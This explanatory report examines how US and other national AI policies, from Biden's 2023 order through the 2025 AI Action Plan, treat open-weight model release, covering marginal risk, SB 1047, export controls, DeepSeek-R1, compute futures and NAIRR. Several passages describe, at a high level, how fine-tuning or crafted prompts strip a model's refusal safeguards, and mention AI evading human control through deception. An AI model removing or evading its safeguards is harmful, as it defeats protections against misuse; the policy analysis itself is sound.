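# How national AI action plans treat the release of open-weight models

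## What open-weight release is and what a national plan can do about it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so people can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed; DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight. A national AI action plan is a government document that sets goals for AI and assigns measures to agencies, and several such plans now take a position on open-weight release. In the United States, open-weight release first came up as a question of risk, when President Biden in 2023 ordered a review of models with widely available weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, treats open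 models mainly as something to encourage. In August 2026, *Open vs. closed* (CNN, 2026) described the United States as the leader in closed models and China as ahead in open ones.

### What a person can do with the weights

A developer trains a model by running many examples through it and adjusting its parameters until the outputs meet the developer's objective. The finished parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model that this money produced and can adapt it with far less computing power than training it took.

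One benefit of downloading a model's weights is privacy. Users of a closed model send their prompts to the provider's servers, but a hospital or a bank that has the weights can run the model on its own machines and keep patient or customer records in-house. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made this point in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), its report in response to Biden's order. The largest models still need data-centre hardware, so mostly organisations that own or rent servers can use them privately.

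Downloaders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. A university might use this to add a language the developer neglected. Other changes need no new data. Engineers can store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, remove parameters, or merge several models into one. Some companies, including OpenAI with GPT-5, sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they keep the weights and can refuse customers.

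Researchers need the weights for much of interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, because an online service returns only the model's outputs, not the computation behind them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main benefits of openness. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in open release.

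The same access lets a user remove a model's safeguards. The provider of a closed model can filter prompts and answers on its servers and suspend accounts, but these controls do not carry over to a downloaded copy. The copy keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but that training is stored in the weights, so more training can reverse it. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident. Methods for making refusals survive tampering remain unreliable. Unskilled users do not have to remove the safeguards themselves, since a competent team can do it once and publish the altered model. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models with crafted prompts, and paid fine-tuning services have been used to remove them, but providers can watch for this and respond.

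### Open-weight and open-source

Companies and journalists often call all of these releases "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a stricter test in its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 (2024). The developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must also publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

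Most famous open models fail this test. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices in organisations, circulated slides that list OLMo and Pythia, both from research groups, as open-source AI and Llama and Mixtral as non-compliant. Bengio and colleagues point to Llama's restrictive licence terms and missing training code. They treat openness as a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights, data and code without restrictions on use.

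Some critics find even the stricter definition too loose. The security researcher Schneier (2024) argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative allows this so that open-source AI can also exist in fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing the data.

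The distinction is decisive for reproducing a model, which requires knowing the data and the code, but it matters much less for misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model, and that licence terms do little to prevent this. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Llama models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work. A government worried about dangerous capabilities therefore has to deal with open-weight releases in general, whatever their developers call them.

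### No recall, and no view of later use

The policy dispute depends on two facts about release. The first is that a developer cannot undo it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters many casual users, but copies on private disks remain. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control, so there was no single site to ask for removal. Flaws are also harder to correct, because the publisher of an open model can only offer a new version and wait for others to adopt it, while the provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its users at once.

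The developer also cannot monitor use after release. It has no logs to search for abuse and no accounts to close, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can easily strip out the marks that identify its text or images as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as watching for abuse on comparable hosted services and inspecting altered versions that people post in public. They concede that these do not fully make up for the lost monitoring, and that providers of closed models also have only a limited view of how customers use the outputs.

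These two facts mean that nearly every precaution has to come before publication, though neither shows that a given release does harm. The privacy that protects the hospital's records also hides the criminal's prompts, and a government cannot remove it for the criminal alone. Developers can, however, release a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, access through a programming interface followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. Bengio and colleagues note that it is still unclear who should answer for harm after a stranger has modified a model.

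### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Much of the argument about whether to allow a release concerns marginal risk, the harm that the release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes it, an analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, presents evidence of what the weights would add, judges how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and judged the evidence at the time insufficient to characterise the marginal risk.

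NTIA adopted the concept of marginal risk. It counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from comparable closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation.

The estimated risk of releasing OpenAI's gpt-oss models in August 2025 depended on which models they were compared with. OpenAI, which wanted to release them, did the testing itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before release, researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and in cybersecurity, with practice hacking challenges. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" risk. Compared with other open-weight models, however, gpt-oss might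 add marginally to biological capability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes that addition as small, because on most of the biology tests some other open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

Both baselines have a flaw. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, by less than a year, Bengio and colleagues estimate, so a comparison with the closed frontier will clear nearly all of them. But an open model can be more dangerous than a closed one with the same score, because people who download it escape the filters and monitoring that apply to the closed model's users. Comparing a release with other open models avoids this problem, but each release raises the level of risk against which the next is judged. In a hypothetical case where ten successive releases each added 3 per cent to the risk from the one before, no single step would look alarming,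 but the risk would end up about a third higher. Bengio and colleagues warn of this build-up, and NTIA cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

Most studies examine already released models, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. NTIA noted this problem in 2024 and expected it to persist unless research and monitoring improved.

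### The levers a government has

The Benton Institute's summary of the NTIA report lists options that run from evaluating evidence, for example on how quickly open models acquire the abilities of closed ones, to restricting access to models. A plan can draw on a wider set of tools than that:

- Permission or prohibition: a law or order can forbid some releases, require approval for them, or excuse open models from duties that closed ones carry, as the European Union does for models that meet its own legal definition.
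- Compute and grants: the state pays for processing time, data or staff that universities and small firms lack, so that more of them can build and publish models.
- Procurement: agencies write conditions into their contracts, and companies that want the sale have to meet them.
- Testing: a public body measures dangerous capabilities and passes on the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works with companies under voluntary agreements, though once weights are public it can test them without the developer's help.
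- Export control: restrictions on selling chips and chip-making equipment make it harder for a rival country to train models, but do nothing about weights that are already online.
- Research funding: grants support work that companies may neglect, such as interpretability or safeguards that survive fine-tuning.
- Promotion abroad: a government helps its companies sell to other countries. Under a US programme of July 2025, groups of firms propose packages of hardware, models and applications, and federal financing supports the ones that officials select.

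Only the first of these governs publication itself. The others affect who can afford to build open models, who uses them and how much anyone knows about them. A government can therefore strongly favour open release without making any rules about it.

### What an action plan is in law

An action plan usually binds nobody outside government, and the American one does not formally bind the agencies either. Three senior officials wrote it over 180 days under a January 2025 executive order, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), counts more than 90 "Recommended Policy Actions" and notes that agencies may consider them but need not carry them out. A recommendation has effect only if someone with legal authority or money acts on it.

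An executive order is the fastest way to put a plan into effect. President Trump signed three on the day the US plan came out, on the procurement of language models, permits for data centres and the export of American AI. The orders bind federal agencies, but the procurement order binds companies only through the contracts they sign. The White House budget office had 120 days to issue guidance, and agencies then had to put the terms into contracts. Under these contracts, a vendor whose model breaches the order's neutrality principles can be required to pay the cost of taking it out of service.

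An order cannot provide new money, because only Congress can appropriate it. The January 2025 order, as reproduced on the trade-law site CustomsMobile, applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations". Steidler, in *Five Things to Know from Today's White House AI Action Plan*, found no calls for large federal appropriations in the plan. Agencies can still spend the money they have. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee briefing for a hearing that January, describes an Allen Institute for AI project to build open models for science, with $75 million from the National Science Foundation and $77 million from the chip company Nvidia.

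Duties on private companies generally need a statute or a regulation backed by one. Such rules can exist independently of any plan. China's Interim Measures on generative AI services, for example, have been in force since 2023 and apply to open and closed models alike, as Özcan and colleagues point out. Another reason to legislate is to make arrangements last. The Commerce Secretary reorganised CAISI and gave it new tasks in June 2025 by his own decision, and a successor could presumably do the same. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power and data, has run as a pilot since 2024. The plan recommends laying the foundations for a lasting version, but a bill, the CREATE AI Act, would formally establish it. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved the bill in 2024, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025.

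## 2023 to mid-2025: US policy moves from reviewing risk to promoting openness

*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, has one short section on models with widely available weights. It describes substantial benefits for innovation and substantial security risks, and gives the removal of safeguards as its example of a risk. Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report with recommendations. Officials had to ask about the dangers of fine-tuning, the benefits for research, including safety research, and voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage both. The section did not limit what developers could publish.

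The review covered only "dual-use foundation models". Biden's order defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards still counts, which makes sense for open weights because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards.

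Biden's order also required companies to tell the government when they trained such models, who held the weights, how they protected them and how the models performed in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It covered open and closed models equally, and developers did not need permission to release either kind.

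### What NTIA weighed

NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that carried out the review, asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and published its report that July. It used marginal risk as its test to avoid restricting open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. The test's comparison with weights already in circulation mattered only for policies that would restrict publication, since such policies cannot retrieve older models.

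Few of the feared harms had much evidence by that test. On weapons, NTIA found that no model at the time, open or closed, helped users more than information already on the internet. Making a pathogen or a toxin also takes skill and laboratory equipment that a model does not supply. The agency was more concerned about future models, particularly those trained on confidential or specially selected data, or those much better at multi-step reasoning.

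NTIA judged it unclear how much open-weight models add to the risk of cyberattacks, because attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years and hackers might not bother to switch to open models. It thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing. Open weights also help defenders, because a company can adapt a model to detect threats.

The evidence was much stronger for sexual abuse imagery. People were already using open models to make realistic sexual images of children, and of real adults without their consent. They needed only a set of images to fine-tune a model for this, whereas the provider of a closed model can block such requests. But the models involved had well under 10 billion parameters, the minimum NTIA used in applying Biden's definition. The best-documented harm therefore came from models outside the review's formal scope. NTIA discussed the harm anyway and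 warned that parameter counts are a poor guide to capability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, too small to qualify, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

The report also examined how publishing weights would affect competition with foreign rivals. In mid-2024, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. NTIA was concerned that rival states would download them, save the cost of training and use them for military purposes, which would undercut export controls meant to limit those states' computing power. But publication could also spread American technology. Developing countries with access to good American weights might use fewer models from a rival, and the United States would have more influence over international norms.

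Other benefits were less speculative. Llama 2, for example, had let outside researchers study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to steer a model's answers. Independent auditors could also check a developer's safety claims more easily with the weights, though a full examination would require data and code as well.

### Why NTIA chose to monitor

NTIA considered restricting release, promoting it, or monitoring the risks while keeping the ability to respond. Restrictions could have included bans, export controls, licences for recipients of the weights, or compulsory staged release. The agency accepted that restrictions might keep models trained on biological data away from people seeking weapons, and might slow rival states. But they would also hamper safety research and could push investment and talent to more permissive countries. Some commenters argued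 that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. The risk would also persist despite US restrictions if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them.

The agency also declined to recommend a hands-off policy or promotion through subsidies, procurement and favourable rules. Either approach would help small firms and academic researchers but leave the government less able to understand or reduce new risks. If a published model created a new biological or cyber threat, promotion would make that model easier for everyone to get.

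NTIA recommended monitoring in three steps: collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if the evidence crosses them. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. They would also decide which models should undergo testing before their weights became public. Intervention would be justified when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, and it could target something other than the weights. If a model helped people build a dangerous object, for instance, the government might control the materials.

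Much of NTIA's plan depended on closed models staying ahead of open ones. NTIA expected open models to reach similar abilities within months or years, so tests of the best closed models could serve as a warning. It called this interval the "policymaking runway" because restrictions work best before an open model acquires the capability. The plan also required staff and expertise that the government lacked, and NTIA admitted that it could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

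*NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation* (2024), the press release that accompanied the report, had a more confident title than the findings justified. The report concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Developers were still free to publish model weights, and the question of whether to restrict them in future remained open.

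### SB 1047 and the modified copy

California's legislature, meanwhile, was considering Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have put duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of open models.

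The most contentious question SB 1047 raised for open release was who was responsible for a copy of a model that someone else had modified. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) classes such copies as "covered model derivatives", along with unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Under the bill, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new model and assumed the developer's duties. Below those thresholds, the original developer's duties still covered derivatives.

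Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It had to take reasonable care to add safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or enabling such harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. A developer that knew others could cheaply remove its safeguards would have had to count that as part of the risk.

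As worded, the clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, far more than it costs to remove a model's refusals. Developers could hardly have relied on this gap, because the bill separately required them to test for the risks of post-training modifications, which it defined to include the removal of safeguards.

Other parts of the bill made allowances for open release. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to NTIA's idea of marginal risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability as also limited to models that developers "directly control", but the bill's duties of reasonable care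 had no such general limit.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models, and that the bill would hold them responsible for other people's misuse. This is a strong objection to liability for every use, but a weaker one to a duty limited to catastrophic harm, because removing safeguards is a well-known attack. It is uncertain how much this duty would have restricted the open release of frontier models, since that depended on what a court would accept as reasonable care for a model whose safeguards could not be made permanent.

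The legislature passed the bill in August over opposition from much of Silicon Valley, including the closed developer OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no court had to decide the question. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His objections did not concern open weights or modified copies. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

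### An export rule for closed weights only

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration imposed export controls on model weights, but only those of closed models. On 13 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with the sale of advanced chips. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) also announced controls on "certain closed" model weights, meaning those of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies needed a licence to send these weights to many destinations. The law-firm summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes an exception for transfers to companies headquartered in allied and partner countries.

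BIS exempted published weights, as American export rules generally do for information that is already public. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, because restricting such a model achieves little when a rival can download a better one. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. Oddly, a company needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre in a restricted country, but could have avoided the requirement by publishing them for anyone to download. Companies were unlikely to do this because of the commercial value of a frontier model.

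The rule also had an economic aim. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), the Biden administration wrote that it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Biden's officials therefore wanted other countries to build on American technology before the Trump administration did, though they pursued this mainly through chips and trusted data centres.

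BIS gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that BIS told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement. BIS said publicly that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries placed in a lower tier for chip purchases. It did not argue against controlling closed weights, but that control ended with the rest of the rule before any company had to comply.

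### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason in steps before answering, under a licence that allows almost any use. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's closed model o1 in mathematics and coding. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

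The reported cost caused much of the alarm. DeepSeek had put the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, at 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips, so it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent to reach that point. The amount of computation is more informative. Multiplying V3's 37 billion active parameters by its 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, and then by six, the usual rule of thumb, gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. This is roughly a thirtieth of the threshold in Biden's order, SB 1047 and the AI Diffusion Rule, so none of the three would have covered the model that worried Washington most.

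R1 also weakened the assumptions behind NTIA's advice. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December, so policymakers had between six weeks and four months to prepare for this kind of reasoning before an open model caught up. That model was Chinese, and American companies were downloading it, whereas NTIA had worried about rivals using American weights. NTIA's warning that foreign releases could defeat American restrictions was no longer hypothetical.

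Not everyone in Washington concluded that the United States should release more open-weight models. Within days, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, worded so broadly that critics thought it could make downloading DeepSeek's models a crime. Others wanted to keep DeepSeek's app off government devices because it sends users' data to China, a concern that does not apply when someone runs the weights on their own machines. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, a technique called distillation. If so, keeping its weights private had not fully protected OpenAI's work.

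Supporters of tighter chip controls could also draw support from the episode. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier American limits and which the US government blocked only in October 2023. V3's success therefore showed little about how well the later, stricter controls worked. It showed more clearly that if Americans withheld their models' weights, developers elsewhere had a capable and free alternative. This strengthened the case for promoting open weights, but it did not resolve NTIA's worry about a future model that helped people build weapons.

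### A new order and a public consultation

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day DeepSeek published R1. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a list of Biden-era orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NTIA's report, which Biden's order had commissioned, remained available, but the revocation ended the reporting duties that would have supplied some of the evidence NTIA wanted.

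Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made "global AI dominance" the goal of policy and directed officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that hindered that goal, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. It also directed them to write the action plan. The order does not mention open weights, but the White House's request for comments on the plan in February 2025 listed open-source development as a suggested topic. More than 10,000 people and organisations had replied by the deadline of 15 March.

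The companies' requests largely matched their business interests. Meta, which publishes its Llama models and earns its money from advertising, asked the administration not to impose export controls on open models, arguing that controls would stop the United States from competing and leave other countries to build on Chinese models. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, asked the government to treat open research as the basis of American competitiveness and to fund shared computing and data for researchers through NAIRR. It also argued that open models have security benefits because an agency can inspect them and run them on a network with no outside connection.

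OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In its submission, it concentrated on Chinese models. It described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and compared the risk of relying on it to the risk of using Huawei equipment. It proposed that the countries with the freest access to American chips should ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create other security risks. It was unclear whether the ban would cover DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable weights or both, though the privacy risk comes mainly from the service. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would publish an open-weight model.

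Anthropic, whose models are all closed, drew a different lesson from R1. It reported that R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when their wording made the malicious purpose obvious. Anthropic asked the government to develop the ability to quickly test any model released on the internet, foreign or American, for capabilities that matter to national security, and to tighten controls on chips. NTIA had recommended similar testing, but testing prevents harm only if officials see the model before its release or can act afterwards.

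The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, went furthest, calling for mandatory off-switches on advanced systems and a moratorium on developing any that might escape human control. Developers cannot switch off downloaded copies, so California's legislators had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Without a similar exception, a federal off-switch rule would have effectively banned publishing the weights of advanced models.

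## July 2025: the US plan endorses open-weight models

The Trump administration's action plan, published on 23 July 2025, endorsed the active promotion of open models, which NTIA had declined to recommend a year earlier. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) covers the subject in one passage, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", with two paragraphs of argument and five recommended actions. No other part of the plan mentions open weights, as the copy in the policy database AGORA shows (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

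### The argument for open models

The plan argues that startups can use open models flexibly without depending on a closed model's provider. A company that builds on a closed model has to accept the provider's prices and terms, and may have to rework its product when the provider retires the model. A company that has a model's weights can keep using the same version indefinitely and move it from one host to another. It still needs chips to run the model, and the plan's first recommended action addresses that need.

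America's AI Action Plan also says that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to the vendor of a closed model. NTIA described this benefit of open-weight models in 2024. It matters most on networks with no outside connection. Other customers often face less of an obstacle than the passage suggests, because vendors of closed models also sell access through cloud services that the government has approved for sensitive data.

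The remaining reason is academic research, which fits open-source AI better than open weights. According to the plan, rigorous experiments often require a model's training data as well as its weights. Most developers of open-weight models publish only the weights. The passage doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of release, so it endorses Llama as much as OLMo, and none of the five actions encourages developers to disclose their training data.

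America's AI Action Plan also supports open models on foreign policy grounds. It calls for the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values" because open models could become global standards in parts of business and in academic research, and therefore have "geostrategic value". This is plausible, because developers write tools for a popular model and train variants of it, which makes switching harder. But anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Foreign users could just as easily retrain an American model to remove the values its developer gave it.

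The strategic claim is hard to reconcile with the plan's chapter on diplomacy, which promises to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Adversaries can download published weights on the same terms as allies. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the support for open models as unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. The plan does not address this conflict. One possible reply is that after R1, Chinese developers had less to gain from American weights, while everyone else had a Chinese alternative to them.

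According to the passage, the decision whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". This policy rejects both federal approval before release and any duty to publish, but it has no legal force. Congress and the states could still legislate, and BIS kept its powers under export law. Developers could also decide not to release their models openly. A week after the plan came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that his company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

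The passage names no risk of open release, although Biden's order had mentioned the removal of safeguards and NTIA had examined weapons, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery. The plan discusses risk in other sections. Its introduction promises to prevent misuse and theft of advanced technology and to monitor for unforeseen risks. A later section calls for balancing the spread of cutting-edge AI with national security, and another recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks in partnership with developers. None of these sections covers what happens if CAISI finds a dangerous capability in a model whose developer is about to publish the weights.

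### A financial market for compute

To address the cost of chips, America's AI Action Plan first recommends that buyers and sellers trade computing power as they trade commodities. Companies that want large-scale computing power must often sign long contracts with hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, and most academics and many startups cannot afford these contracts. Under the proposal, buyers could pay today's price for immediate delivery on a spot market, or use a forward contract to agree today on a price for later delivery. NIST, OSTP and the NAIRR pilot were to work with industry to help such a market mature.

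NIST, which sets measurement standards, could help because GPU-hours are not a uniform product. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) explains that providers of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, offer it in different cluster sizes, regions and levels of service. But none of the three bodies regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) does, but the passage does not mention it.

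Private exchanges took up the idea. On 11 August 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs several American derivatives exchanges, announced that it planned to list two compute futures on 5 October, pending regulatory review. A future is a standardised forward contract traded on an exchange. One would track the hourly rent of an H100 and the other that of the newer B200, both measured by the data company Silicon Data. Each contract would cover 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes monthly contracts extending three years ahead.

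The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) followed eight days later. It asked what an exchange should consider before listing such products, and the public had until 20 October to reply, according to Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026). The CFTC proposed no rules, but it cited the action plan's recommendation, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026) notes. Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product.

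CME missed its launch date. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval by early October. On 23 October, Duffy was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later", according to Basar (2026) in *CME on Track for Record Year*. By the end of that month, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and exchanges were still preparing to launch, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. CME's futures were therefore not trading in mid-2026, a year after the plan, and still lacked approval in late October.

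### What 60 days of computing would cost

A startup that needs 1,000 H100s for 60 days would use 1.44 million GPU-hours (1,000 × 60 × 24), about half of what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. If its only offer is a one-year contract for the same chips, it would have to buy 8.76 million GPU-hours (1,000 × 365 × 24), about six times as many as it needs.

Rental prices for H100 GPUs vary widely. IntuitionLabs, in an October 2026 update, gives $5.97 per GPU-hour for prepaid blocks of time on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, written for the compute marketplace Akash, reports on-demand prices of about $2 to $12 and a market median near $3.39. Longer contracts usually cost less per hour, but *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*, from earlier in 2026, does not state the contract length for its figure. It may be a one-year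 rate, since SemiAnalysis reported the same 40 per cent rise in *The Great GPU Shortage* when it launched an index of one-year H100 contracts.

| Price per H100-hour | 60 days (1.44 million GPU-hours) | One year (8.76 million GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $5.97 (AWS prepaid blocks) | $8.6 million | $52.3 million |
| $3.39 (median on-demand price) | $4.9 million | $29.7 million |
| $2.35 (possibly a one-year rate) | $3.4 million | $20.6 million |

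At the AWS price, the one-year contract would cost the startup $43.7 million more than the 60 days it needs. Even at a discounted long-term rate of $2.35, a year costs $20.6 million, which is more than twice the price of 60 days from AWS, or $14.30 for each GPU-hour the startup uses. The startup could try to sublet the chips for the other ten months, but it would lose money if rents fell.

CME's futures would not solve this problem, because they settle in cash rather than chips and so protect only against price changes. A startup planning to train in six months could buy about 1,970 contracts, enough to cover 1.44 million GPU-hours. If rents then rose by 40 per cent, from $3.39 to about $4.75 per GPU-hour, its bill would rise by about $1.95 million. The futures would pay it roughly that amount, provided its own rent moved with the index. Renting for 60 days instead of a year, at the same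 $3.39 rate, would save it $24.8 million.

The futures might still help indirectly. Chip owners ask for long contracts partly to protect themselves against falling rents, and they might accept shorter ones if they could insure against a fall. AWS already sells some short-term capacity in blocks, so the plan proposed to deepen a market that partly exists. Academics would gain little from it, since even the cheapest 60-day rental in the table costs $3.4 million.

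### NAIRR

Two of the actions concern NAIRR, a research resource led by the National Science Foundation (NSF) that academics can use without paying commercial rates for computing. The first is to bring in more computing, models, data and software from private companies. The NAIRR pilot already drew on such contributions. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) counts 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners that contribute resources in kind, and Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies.

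The pilot connected just over 400 research teams and educators with these resources in its first 18 months, up to the time of the plan. By mid-2026 the total was about 900, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), so the pace had risen from about 22 a month to about 42. The number of companies seems not to have grown, since NSF now refers to "over 25" private partners. These counts don't show how much computing time each team received, which determines whether a team could train its own model or only experiment with someone else's.

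The other NAIRR action is to build a "lean and sustainable" operation that can outlast the pilot, which Government Executive reports had been due to expire in January 2026. On 2 September 2025, six weeks after the plan, NSF called for proposals to run an operations centre and cited the plan's recommendation. Applicants had until February 2026. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the award, worth $35 million over five years, and would run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

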